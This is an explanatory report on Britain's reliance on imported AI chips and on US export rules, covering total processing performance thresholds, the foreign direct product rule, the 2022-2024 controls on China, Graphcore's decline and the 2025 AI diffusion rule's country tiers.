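# Britain's dependence on imported AI chips and the US export rules that govern them

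## What AI accelerators are, where they come from and how US export law reaches them

An AI accelerator is a chip that does many of an AI model's calculations at the same time. The best known are the American company Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Britain runs accelerators in public supercomputers and a growing number of private data centres, but no factory in the country can make a leading one. American firms design almost all of them, a Taiwanese firm makes most of them, and the United States claims legal authority over them wherever they are.

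That authority rests on the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on trade in goods and technology with both civil and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Since October 2022 BIS has used the EAR to keep advanced chips away from China, and some of those rules also affect allies that buy the same chips. British buyers have mostly needed no licence, but this depends on US rules, which BIS rewrote in January 2025 and again in November 2026, both times in ways that concerned data centres in Britain.

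### What an accelerator does

A neural network stores what it has learned as a list of numbers called weights. To run the network, a computer multiplies its inputs by the weights and adds up the products. A single layer that turns 10,000 numbers into 10,000 others needs 100 million multiplications and about as many additions. Few of these steps depend on another's result, so a chip that does thousands of them at once finishes far sooner than a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor of an ordinary computer, which has fewer but more versatile cores. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022 and is still a common standard of comparison, has special circuits called tensor cores that multiply and add blocks of numbers.

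An accelerator can only calculate as fast as its memory supplies the numbers. The main version of Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read all of it in about a fortieth of a second, at 3.35 terabytes per second. The chip has to read through a chatbot's weights for each new piece of text, so memory speed often limits a chatbot more than arithmetic speed does. Large models also need more than one chip. Manufacturers put four or eight H100s in a server, connect them with links that carry 900 gigabytes per second, and then connect the servers. Each chip can draw up to 700 watts, so a country that wants accelerators also needs the electricity and cooling to run them.

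### From a design file to Bristol

Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol, is one destination for imported AI chips. It runs on Nvidia modules that pair a Hopper GPU, from the same generation as the H100, with an Nvidia CPU called Grace.

The module begins in California as a design file that fixes the positions of tens of billions of transistors. Neither Nvidia nor AMD, its main American rival, owns a chip factory. Both send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' chips, and for leading accelerators that foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC builds up the circuit on a silicon wafer in dozens of layers. The finest layers require lithography machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. ASML gets the light source from its subsidiary in San Diego. American companies also supply much of the chip-design software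 and many of the foundry's other machines, for depositing, etching and inspecting the layers, which matters for how US export law applies.

A packaging plant, often TSMC's own, mounts the finished processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory described above, side by side on a common base. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of this memory, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. A server manufacturer then builds the packages into cabinets. For Isambard-AI, that manufacturer was Hewlett Packard Enterprise, another American company, and the cabinets went to Bristol.

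China supplies raw materials much earlier in the chain. It produces nearly all of the world's newly refined gallium and more than half of its germanium, and in August 2023 it began requiring licences to export either. Accelerators consist mostly of silicon, so a shortage of these metals would first affect the data-centre equipment around them. Gallium is used in efficient power converters and in the lasers that send data between machines, and germanium is used in the glass of optical fibres.

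### Where Britain takes part

Britain's strongest position is in design. Arm, in Cambridge, designs processor cores and the instruction sets that software uses to run on them, and licenses them to other companies to use in their own chips. Nvidia's Grace is one of these chips, so every module in Bristol contains technology that originated in Britain. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) calls Arm the country's most valuable company and notes that it has begun to produce its own CPU. Two things limit the bargaining power this gives Britain. Arm's technology is in the module's CPU, which prepares and distributes the work, while the GPU, which Nvidia designed, does the heavy arithmetic. Arm is also majority-owned by SoftBank, a Japanese group.

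Britain's second strength is compound semiconductors, which combine two or more elements (gallium nitride, for example) instead of using silicon alone. They work well in power electronics and optical links, the parts of a data centre that depend on gallium. The UK government points to large plants in Britain run by Seagate and Vishay Intertechnology, both multinationals with headquarters abroad. It also lists photonics, hardware security, a strong research base and a group of young chip companies as strengths.

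The plan does not list leading-edge manufacturing, high-bandwidth memory or lithography among British strengths, although it argues for public spending and would be expected to describe those strengths generously. Its foreword rules out trying to reproduce the whole supply chain at home. This is hard to fault as economics, since no country has the whole chain, including the United States. But the United States holds enough of it to make rules for other countries.

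### How a chip from Taiwan comes under American law

The EAR cover exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. An export moves an item out of the United States. A re-export moves an item already subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes the user or use of such an item within one foreign country. Under these rules, shipping a cabinet of accelerators from Taiwan to Bristol is a re-export, even if no part of it has ever been in the United States. If the owner in Bristol later sells it to a company in Leeds, that is an in-country transfer. Keeping it in Bristol but using it for a different purpose can also be an in-country transfer.

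A Taiwanese product can fall under the EAR because of the foreign direct product rule, which brings foreign goods under US law based on the tools used to make them. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets out several versions of the rule, and paragraph (h) covers advanced computing. A chip can meet that paragraph's conditions in two ways. It can be the direct product of certain technology or software that is itself under the EAR, such as listed design software. It can also be made in a plant that is the direct product of listed American technology, or that has a "major component" that is. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including test equipment. Since leading foundries all rely on American machines, the second way covers practically every advanced chip in the world, regardless of the designer's nationality.

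The rule also depends on where the chip is going, and Britain's position under this condition has changed. The November 2024 version of paragraph (h) covered chips bound for countries of concern to Washington, and chips bound for any country if the customer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. It did not cover a Taiwanese chip bound for a British company in Britain. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which sorted all countries into three tiers, extended the scope to the whole world. BIS never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, but the worldwide scope survived. The law firm Morrison Foerster treats this as a major development in its own right in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). New accelerators arriving in Bristol therefore come under the EAR by default.

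An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. BIS asks first whether the item is within its jurisdiction, then whether that item requires a licence for its particular destination, customer and use. At the end of 2026, AI chips sold to an ordinary British buyer are subject to the EAR but do not need a licence, and the rules currently place few demands on the buyer.

### 3A090, 4A090 and the control list

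Whether an item needs a licence depends first on what it is. BIS assigns each controlled item a code on its Commerce Control List. BIS's *Part 738* divides the list into ten categories, including 3 for electronics and 4 for computers. The letter A in a code marks equipment and components, as opposed to software or technology. Code 3A090 covers advanced chips and, in one of its paragraphs, high-bandwidth memory. Code 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain such chips. Items that belong elsewhere on the list but contain an equally powerful chip carry the suffix ".z" and get much the same treatment.

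A computer falls under 4A090 if any single chip inside it qualifies on its own. Exporters objected, and one asked BIS to exempt civilian products that merely happened to contain a controlled chip, comparing the rule to the notoriously strict American controls on arms. BIS refused in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), because an exemption would have encouraged people to ship controlled chips inside other goods. It did confirm that 4A090 is for general-purpose computers. That excludes products such as network security boxes and DNA sequencers, but not supercomputers.

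### Total processing performance

BIS uses a numerical measure of performance to decide which chips count as advanced. In its first controls, in 2022, it multiplied a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation. Exporters complained that the regulations did not define an "operation" and that the industry had no agreed meaning for the term. BIS agreed, and in 2023 it introduced total processing performance (TPP), with a stricter definition.

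The bit length is the number of binary digits that the chip uses for each value it multiplies. A chip can work with long, precise numbers or with short, rough ones, and it gets through more of the short ones. For each format in turn, one takes the highest rate the chip can reach in theory, in trillions of operations per second, and multiplies it by the bit length. The largest of the results is the TPP:

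TPP = the highest value of (trillions of dense operations per second × bit length)

BIS writes the formula with an extra factor of two because it counts combined multiply-and-add steps, each containing two operations. Manufacturers already count both operations in their data sheets, so calculations using those figures should omit the factor.

It is easy to mistake the H100's advertised rate for its "dense" rate, which is the one BIS counts. Nvidia's tensor cores can skip the zeros in networks where half of the weights, in a regular pattern, are zero, and Nvidia says this doubles the normal rate. The company's H100 data sheet advertises the doubled figures, so they have to be halved to get the dense rate.

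| Number format on the H100 | Advertised rate (trillions per second) | Dense rate | Bit length | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, tensor cores | 67 | 67 | 64 | 4,288 |
| 32-bit, standard | 67 | 67 | 32 | 2,144 |
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 1,979 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |
| 8-bit, tensor cores | 3,958 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |

The H100 therefore has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 at which the first controls apply. The 16-bit and 8-bit rows give the same result because halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed. The formula includes bit length so that a manufacturer can't change a chip's score by quoting a different format. Scores also differ between versions of the H100. Nvidia sells a lower-power version, the H100 NVL, whose advertised 16-bit rate of 1,671 trillion works out at a TPP of about 13,400.

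TPP does not measure memory speed. Nvidia's later H200 has the same arithmetic circuits as the H100, and so the same TPP, but its faster memory lets it run large models noticeably faster. When BIS relaxed its policy on some sales to China in January 2026, it set one ceiling of 21,000 TPP and another on memory bandwidth, and the H200 falls below both (BIS, 2026).

TPP can also be added up across chips to give a total for a data centre or a country. The diffusion rule used such totals, and BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) announced a running tally of the TPP licensed to each country with an allocation. The remote access rule of November 2026, on renting computing power to companies from restricted countries, applies above a total TPP of 12 million, or about 758 H100s at 15,832 each.

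### Countries, customers and uses

The export rules depend on the destination as well as the item. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, with A broadly for partners and D for countries of concern. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* lists the United Kingdom in groups A:1 to A:5 and in none of the D groups. The first four groups follow membership of international arrangements: the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods, and its counterparts for missiles, for chemical and biological weapons and for nuclear supplies. A:5 is BIS's own list of close partners and is not based on a treaty.

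China and Russia are in D:5, the group for countries under a US arms embargo. Macau is in other D groups but not D:5, so the chip rules refer to "D:5 or Macau". Below, "restricted countries" means the D:5 countries and Macau. Taiwan, where the chips come from, is in neither A:1 nor A:5, so rules that favour those groups have to mention it separately.

The listing gives British companies more than the right to buy chips. Under the November 2026 rule, a company that designs advanced chips can work with foreign foundries more easily if it counts as an "authorized" designer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that designers with headquarters outside A:1, A:5 and Taiwan cannot qualify, and that Israeli firms faced immediate disruption unless they already had separate approval. A British start-up meets the headquarters condition, but BIS decides which countries do. The agency's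 *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists a downgrade in status among the possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion.

Some controls depend on who the customer is or what the chips are for. These end-use and end-user controls can require a licence even in a country that otherwise needs none. The most important for Britain is the headquarters test, under which the London subsidiary of a Chinese company cannot buy H100s for a London data centre without a licence, although a British company can. Whether a control applies often depends on what the seller knows. The EAR defines "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the rules by choosing not to ask.

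BIS can also act without writing a general rule, by informing a particular company that certain goods, customers or uses carry an unacceptable risk. The company then needs a licence for them. The trade calls this notice an "is-informed" letter. It can take effect at once, without public consultation, and the recipient's competitors and customers may not learn of it until somebody discloses it. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the remote access rule includes this power too. A country that imports all of its accelerators therefore cannot judge its exposure from the published rules alone, because a letter to one American supplier could interrupt deliveries without any change to the regulations.

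In 2009, and again in 2014, BIS took the view that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, since the customer received neither hardware nor code. This left a large gap in the rules for a long time. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that data centres could therefore serve customers to whom nobody could legally have shipped the chips. The November 2026 rule narrows this gap but otherwise keeps the old interpretation.

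### Three ways to depend on a supplier

Britain's dependence on American chips can mean any of three things, which fail at different speeds and call for different remedies.

A country may depend on its supplier for new chips. Deliveries could stop because of a licence requirement, an earthquake or blockade in Taiwan, or a shortage in which Nvidia served bigger customers first. The harm would come slowly, because the machines already in Bristol would keep working but fall further behind newer ones each year.

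Keeping installed chips running may also depend on the supplier. Accelerators need spare parts, repairs, security fixes and a lot of software, most of which comes from the company that designed the chip. Nvidia, for example, bundles the H100 NVL with a five-year subscription to its business software. US law also covers this upkeep. BIS made clear in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that a software key, the code that unlocks a product or renews the right to use it, comes under controls that match those on the product. If BIS restricted the chips, renewing the keys could need a licence too.

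Finally, a country may need permission to use the chips as it wishes. This is the least familiar kind of dependence, since it can bind an owner who has paid for the hardware and can maintain it without help. The EAR have long forbidden anyone to use or service an item knowing that it changed hands in breach of the rules. BIS apparently saw a need to reassure data centre operators when it issued guidance on advanced computing items in May 2026. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reports that those acting in good faith and otherwise complying with the EAR did not have to stop using or servicing their chips because of the guidance, "until further notice", so BIS can withdraw that assurance. The November rule goes further by requiring a new licence if chips already installed abroad start to serve certain customers.

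BIS has no inspectors with powers in Britain, and a British company with no American business might be tempted to ignore a condition on how it uses its chips. But BIS can still penalise the company by restricting its future purchases. It has warned data centres that already serve restricted customers on a large scale that they must obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". This threat is only effective if the company needs to buy more chips that the US controls, so a country with another source of good chips would have much less to fear from it.

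That other source is hard to find. A stock of spare parts helps with upkeep but does not remove the need for US permission. Neither does British ownership of the data centre, because the EAR apply to the chip regardless of who owns the site. Even a British-designed chip would come under the foreign direct product rule if its TPP were high enough and a foundry made it with American equipment. Its buyers would no longer depend on Nvidia's delivery schedule or software, but they would face the same BIS controls.

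## 2022 to 2024: US controls aimed at China while Britain bought freely

The American rules on AI chips began as controls on China. BIS issued the first in October 2022, widened it a year later and added to it in December 2024. During this time an ordinary British buyer could order as many accelerators as it could pay for. The British government paid for two AI supercomputers that used them, and decided not to try making leading chips at home. In 2024 SoftBank of Japan bought the best-known British designer of AI accelerators.

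### October 2022: a licence for China

Under the first rule, a chip needed a licence to go to China if it both scored at least 4,800 on the measure that BIS later refined into TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Link speed matters because training a large model involves many chips that have to keep sharing results. BIS noted that 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second would be enough to reach 4,800. Nvidia's A100, a common choice for training at the time, could perform 312 trillion and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it narrowly met both conditions.

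BIS would presume against granting these licences. The same rule restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers above a certain size and machines for making advanced chips. BIS said advanced computing would help China design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, plan military operations and monitor its own citizens. Because China deliberately merges civilian and military research, BIS considered it hard to tell harmless orders from dangerous ones, so it controlled exports to the whole country. It added Macau in January 2023 for fear that chips would pass through it.

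The United States made its rule without its allies, so Britain had no vote on it. Many companies objected that the US should first have sought agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Britain does have a vote. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, replied that the danger was too urgent to wait and that it was acting in anticipation of an agreement. Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so agreement might never have come.

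### October 2023: more chips and more countries

Nvidia responded to the first rule with two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, which did AI arithmetic as fast as the originals but had slower links to other chips. In its 2023 rule, BIS said it had learned that some chips the first rule did not cover could train AI models nearly as well as those it did. It dropped the condition on links, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under control, and the new rule covered both the A800 and H800.

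That left another way round the rule, which was to buy a larger number of small chips that each scored below 4,800. To close it, BIS introduced a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Only the parts of a chip made with three-dimensional transistors count towards the area. BIS then sorted chips into two paragraphs of code 3A090 and put the more powerful ones in paragraph a.

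| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A chip of 300 square millimetres with a TPP of 1,800, for example, has a density of 6, so it falls under paragraph a despite a TPP well below 4,800. BIS exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that were not designed or marketed for data centres, which spared most gaming hardware. It also created a licence exception for the chips in paragraph b and for the most powerful gaming chips. Exporters could send these to China if they notified BIS and it raised no objection within 25 days.

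BIS also extended the licence requirement to more countries, after seeing credible reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. Chips bound for any country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 now needed a licence, unless the country was also in partner group A:5 or A:6. This added Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, among others. BIS would normally approve applications for these countries, while still presuming against sales to China.

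### How the headquarters test reached Britain

Restricting chip sales by country does not stop a Chinese company from opening a data centre in a friendly one. BIS feared that Chinese firms would go on training AI models by "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries", so it also restricted sales based on who the customer was. Even in an A:5 country such as Britain, a sale would need a licence if the seller knew that the chips were for a company that had its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country.

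Under the 2023 rule, a British data centre's access to H100s depended on its ultimate parent company. A data centre in Slough owned by a British pension fund could order the chips freely. One owned by a Beijing cloud company needed a licence, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial. This applied even if the data centre was registered in Britain, employed British staff and was owned through an Irish holding company. Buying through a British firm would not avoid the requirement, since a seller who knew where the chips were going would still need the licence. If the Beijing company bought the pension fund's data centre, that site's next order would need a licence too.

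At the end of 2024, a Chinese-owned company in Britain could still rent chips that it could not buy, because BIS did not count renting over a network as an export. BIS knew of this gap in 2023 and asked cloud providers to comment on possible rules for checking their customers' identity. It proposed such checks in January 2024, issued guidance on cloud access to AI chips in May 2025, and dealt with renting and the meaning of the headquarters test in its remote access rule of November 2026.

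### December 2024: memory and machinery

By the end of 2024 BIS was paying more attention to the accelerators that China might build itself. The December rule added high-bandwidth memory to the control list as 3A090.c, because advanced AI models need it. The new paragraph covers memory that delivers more than two gigabytes per second per square millimetre. BIS also restricted more chipmaking equipment, extended the foreign direct product rule to such equipment made abroad, and added Chinese chip factories and toolmakers to its Entity List, which lists organisations that face extra licence requirements.

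The 4,800 threshold did not change. Buyers of finished accelerators noticed little difference, because BIS treats memory that a manufacturer has already packaged with a processor as part of that processor. Britain had no large maker of high-bandwidth memory that could lose Chinese orders. The provision on software keys was the most clearly relevant to British data centres.

An order for a supercomputer in Bristol therefore passed every test in all three rules. The supercomputer contained controlled chips, but Britain was in Country Group A:5 and none of the D groups, the customer was a British university, and the machine was for research.

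### Two British reviews in 2023

Britain's main worry at the time was that it had too little computing power. The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), by an expert panel led by Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and vice-president of research at Google, reported that Britain had 1.3% of the world's compute in November 2022 and none of the 25 fastest machines. Its best public system, ARCHER2 in Edinburgh, ranked 28th, and the top-ranked American machine, Frontier, was 56 times as powerful. Such rankings omit many of the private clusters that companies use to train AI, so the 1.3% figure reflects Britain's share of public scientific computing better than its share of AI computing as a whole.

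The panel found that researchers in Britain had access to fewer than 1,000 A100s, which is less than 5 million TPP in total. The public systems that offered accelerators were full or oversubscribed. Tech Monitor reported that the panel wanted 3,000 of the best accelerators in a new AI Research Resource (AIRR) by the summer of 2023. It also wanted a full exascale machine by 2026, meaning one that can do a million trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, a long format that scientific simulation needs and most AI does not. The government accompanied the review with a £900 million commitment to exascale and AI computing, according to *The UK's Future of Compute Review is published* by techUK, the British technology industry's trade association.

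The panel paid little attention to supply from America, and none of the dates in its timetable concerned where the chips would come from. It did warn about losing access to European computers, because British researchers would have no direct access to Jupiter, the first exascale machine in the European Union's joint programme. It recommended working more closely with the United States.

The government dealt with chip supply separately, in the National Semiconductor Strategy of May 2023. It promised up to £1 billion over ten years, including up to £200 million by 2025, for research, chip design and compound semiconductors. It decided not to seek a factory for leading-edge silicon chips, mainly because of the cost. A few months earlier, TSMC had put the price of its first two plants in Arizona at $40 billion. Ministers argued that Britain should spend its money where it was already strong and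 secure the rest of its chip supply through friendly countries. They announced a semiconductor partnership with Japan at the same time.

Opposition politicians and some chip executives thought the sum far too small and contrasted it with the more than $52 billion in American spending under the CHIPS Act of 2022. They had a point about the industries Britain did want to support, since £1 billion over a decade is not much even for design and compound semiconductors. Their argument is weaker as a case for a leading-edge plant. The foreign direct product rule would still have applied to the plant's most powerful chips, and Britain would have spent tens of billions mainly to be safer from a blockade of Taiwan.

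Buying chips was also much faster than making them, because a new factory takes years to build and more years to get running well. The panel wanted more accelerators within months, and in 2023 the American rules gave Britain no reason to expect difficulty getting them.

### Isambard-AI, Dawn and the Edinburgh machine

In November 2023 the government set aside £300 million for the first two AIRR machines, up from £100 million. Isambard-AI in Bristol received £225 million of it. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built the machine with 5,448 Nvidia Grace Hopper modules, installing 168 in 2024 and the rest in 2025. At the H100's score of about 15,800 TPP per chip, the modules total about 86 million TPP, at least 17 times what the panel had found available to researchers nationwide.

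Computer Weekly gives Isambard-AI's speed as more than 21 exaflops, or 21 million trillion operations per second. That matches the 8-bit rate Nvidia advertises, which is about double the dense rate. Both rates are for low-precision arithmetic, so neither shows that Isambard-AI is about 20 times as fast as the exascale computer the panel had asked for.

Dawn, in Cambridge, was smaller and came from different suppliers. Dell built it with 1,024 of Intel's Data Center GPU Max accelerators, and its first phase was running by the end of 2023. Dawn's share of the £300 million was at most £75 million. Using Intel as well as Nvidia meant that a fault or shortage at one company would not stop both AIRR machines. It gave no protection against a change in American law, because Intel is also an American company, and it had TSMC make the parts of this chip that do the arithmetic. As Hazell (2026) explains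 in *UK Sovereign AI*, the same is true of Dawn's successor, Zenith, which uses technology from AMD.

In October 2023 the Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site for the exascale machine and put the cost at £800 million. In August 2024 the new Labour government cancelled the project, along with £500 million of further spending on AIRR, saying that its predecessor had promised the money without budgeting for it. By then the University of Edinburgh had spent about £31 million on a building for the machine. techUK (2025) blamed inconsistent policy for worsening a shortage of capacity, as many existing systems were nearing the end of their lives. Ministers later revived the plan with £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

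A British spending decision caused the largest loss of planned public compute in Britain between 2022 and 2024. US export controls played no part in it, and the chips for the planned machine would not have needed a US licence at the time.

### Graphcore and the hold of Nvidia's software

Britain had a company that designed its own AI accelerators for data centres. Nigel Toon and Simon Knowles founded Graphcore in Bristol in 2016, and by the end of 2020 investors valued it at almost $2.8 billion. Unlike a GPU, its chip, the Intelligence Processing Unit, kept its memory on the same piece of silicon as its processors. The 2022 version, Bow, had 1,472 cores that could each run a different program, with about 0.9 gigabytes of very fast memory spread among them.

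This worked well for models that fitted into that memory, but language models soon far outgrew it. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion weights and takes up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each. That fits in the memory of five H100s but would fill the on-chip memory of about 390 Bow chips. Graphcore could attach ordinary memory to its servers, but doing so lost much of the speed that had justified the design.

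Software was at least as great an obstacle. Since 2007 Nvidia has offered CUDA, a set of programming tools and libraries that run only on its own GPUs. Most AI researchers never write CUDA code. They use a framework such as PyTorch, which relies on routines written and tuned by others, and for years the best of those routines were for CUDA. Graphcore had its own software, Poplar, and a version of PyTorch that worked with it, so simple models needed only modest changes to run on its chips, but anything unusual took longer. In 2022 Stanford researchers released FlashAttention, a faster way to run a central step of language models, as CUDA code. Nvidia's customers could use it immediately, while Graphcore's engineers had to write an equivalent for a very different chip.

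The effect reinforces itself. Researchers write code for the chips they and their colleagues already have, and the next buyer chooses those chips because the code exists. A rival chip has to be cheap or fast enough to justify weeks of rewriting code and the risk that some later technique will not run on it. Few customers took that risk with Graphcore. The company had revenue of $2.7 million in 2022 and lost more than $200 million before tax, while Nvidia's data-centre business took in $15 billion in its financial year to January 2023.

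American export rules then led Graphcore to leave the Chinese market. Bow could do 350 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 5,600, but the 2022 rule did not cover it because its links ran at only 320 gigabytes per second. When BIS stopped counting link speed in October 2023, Bow was above the limit, and the foreign direct product rule applied to it even though it was designed in Britain. The following month Graphcore announced that it was ending sales in China and blamed the export controls. Britain was still buying American accelerators without restriction that year.

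Toon had asked ministers in 2023 to reserve part of the £900 million for British hardware. They did not, and neither AIRR machine used Graphcore's chips. An order the size of Isambard-AI would have been worth about a hundred times the company's 2022 revenue, and it would have given British researchers a reason to write software for its chips. But researchers would have had to learn an unfamiliar machine when they were short of computing power and most of their code ran on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia was the safer purchase for a government that wanted results quickly, though each purchase made it harder for the next British designer to find customers.

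SoftBank bought Graphcore in July 2024. It did not disclose the price, but press reports put it at around $600 million, less than the roughly $700 million investors had contributed. Graphcore kept its name and its base in Bristol, and became part of the same Japanese group as Arm.

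## January to May 2025: the AI diffusion rule and Britain's place in its top tier

BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, on 15 January 2025, five days before Joe Biden left office. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, but exempted Britain and 17 other allies from applying for one if buyers accepted certain conditions. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce the rule, so no British buyer had to follow it in practice. It was still the first time the US government had set out how much computing power it would let each country have.

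### A licence for every country

Earlier controls required a licence based on a chip's destination or buyer. The diffusion rule required one for any accelerator in paragraph a of code 3A090, and any computer containing one, whatever the destination. To cover chips made in Taiwan, BIS replaced a list of countries in the foreign direct product rule with the word "worldwide". The rules for the weaker chips in paragraph b did not change, and most gaming cards could still go to any country outside the restricted group under a wider licence exception.

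BIS had previously worried about even small numbers of chips reaching China's armed forces. It now also wanted to influence where any company trained the largest AI models. Training such a model takes thousands of accelerators in one cluster, so BIS reasoned that it could influence the location by controlling large orders and leaving small ones mostly alone.

The rule divides the world into three groups, which commentators soon called tiers, though the text does not use that word.

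| Tier | Members | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies | Exempt from individual licences if the buyer signs a certificate |
| Middle | All other countries, including Poland, Switzerland, India and the United Arab Emirates | Small orders exempt; larger ones need a licence, up to a national cap |
| Bottom | The restricted countries | Presumption of denial, as before |

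The 18 allies were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS said it had chosen places whose governments had acted to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served the common interests of the United States and its partners. It published no assessment of individual countries. The list also differed from A:5, BIS's own group of close partners. Poland and Switzerland belong to A:5, as Britain does, but the rule put them in the middle tier. It put Taiwan in the top tier, though Taiwan is not in A:5.

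### What a British buyer would have signed

British companies would have bought their chips under a new licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, or AIA, which set no limit on quantity. The buyer had to be located in a top-tier country, and both the buyer and its ultimate parent had to be headquartered in one.

Before the first shipment, the future owner of the chips had to sign a certificate, which also covered all later orders. The owner promised to keep the chips away from uses and users that the EAR already prohibited, and not to transfer them without permission from BIS to any company located or headquartered outside the top tier. The owner also agreed not to rent them to such a company for training a model that fell under the rule's new control on model weights, which began at 10^26 operations. The supplier had to send the certificate to BIS only for owners receiving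 a total of 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. Isambard-AI, at about 86 million TPP, would have been far below that figure.

The paperwork was light, but the promises would have restricted what a British owner could do with its chips. A company in Leeds would have needed American permission to sell its old H100s to a buyer in Zurich. A London cloud company could have rented a Warsaw start-up any amount of capacity for running finished models or for smaller training jobs, but not for training a very large model. BIS did not consider renting out chips an export, so it made this restriction a condition of buying them.

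Ownership would also have mattered more. Since 2023 the headquarters test had applied in Britain only to companies from restricted countries. Under the new rule, a data centre in Slough could not have used the AIA exception if its ultimate parent was a Swiss bank or an Emirati investment fund. It would have needed a licence for any large order, and how BIS would decide was unclear because such a site fell under two provisions. One presumed approval for chips going to a top-tier country, while the other limited companies with headquarters in the middle tier to a national cap.

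A separate exception for smaller orders, Low Processing Performance, was open to buyers everywhere except restricted countries and companies from them. It allowed each owner 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, shipped directly rather than through a distributor. The supplier had to tell BIS in advance about any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, roughly 200 H100s. A British university with modest needs might have preferred this route, because the required statement contained no promise about renting. A third exception let private companies receive chips to develop, produce or store them, so that the rule would not interrupt server assembly in middle-tier countries such as Malaysia and Mexico.

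### The same order from Poland

Until January 2025, a university in Poland, a NATO member, could buy accelerators on the same terms as a British one. The diffusion rule put Poland in the middle tier, where every country, from Luxembourg to India, had the same cap of 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. That is about 50,000 H100s, or about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which score around 36,000 TPP each. BIS would presume approval of licences until a country reached its cap and refuse them after that. A government could have its cap raised by up to 100% by giving the US government assurances about protecting the chips.

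A university in Warsaw would have needed a licence to buy a copy of Isambard-AI, while the university in Bristol would not. The machine's 86 million TPP exceeds three years of the small-order allowance and would have used up about 11% of Poland's national cap. The Warsaw university would have had to place a firm order, possibly conditional on approval, before applying, and would normally have had one year to take delivery. BIS would probably have approved the application.

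The difference was much greater for a company that wanted to build at the scale of the leading AI laboratories. The national cap of 50,000 H100s over three years would not have been enough for even one of the largest clusters of the time. To go beyond it, a data centre company in the middle tier had to become a "national validated end user", approved by BIS for one named country. Each approved company had its own allowance, which rose from about 40,000 H100s at the start of 2025 to 100,000 by the end of that year and 320,000 in 2027. According to BIS, these chips did not count against the national cap. BIS set the allowances to keep such clusters about 12 months behind those it thought necessary for the most advanced models.

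In return, the operator had to meet the security standard that the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified cloud data. Its server rooms could have no windows, and it needed either guards patrolling day and night or an alarm system with a response within 15 minutes. BIS also wanted a list of the operator's customers, and the operator's government needed an arrangement with Washington. Poland could therefore have hosted large data centres, but only if the US approved each company that built them.

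The rule would have applied different US export controls within the European Union's single market, because only ten of the 27 member states were in the top tier. A German company could have moved a rack of accelerators from Berlin to its office in Paris under the AIA exception, but would have needed another authorisation to move it to Warsaw.

### Where approved operators could put their chips

A top-tier company that wanted large data centres in middle-tier countries could apply to become a "universal validated end user". One approval covered every country outside the restricted group. Under BIS's rules, an operator with this approval could install no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7% in any single country outside it. An operator headquartered in the United States also had to keep at least half of its total AI computing power there.

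The limits applied to the total TPP of the chips owned by a company, its parents and its subsidiaries. The example below applies them to two companies, one British and one American, that each owned 100,000 identical accelerators.

| | British company | American company |
|---|---|---|
| Most it could place outside the top tier | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Most it could place in any one of those countries | 7,000 | 7,000 |
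| Least it had to keep in its home country | none | 50,000 |
| Most it could place in Britain | 100,000 | 50,000 |
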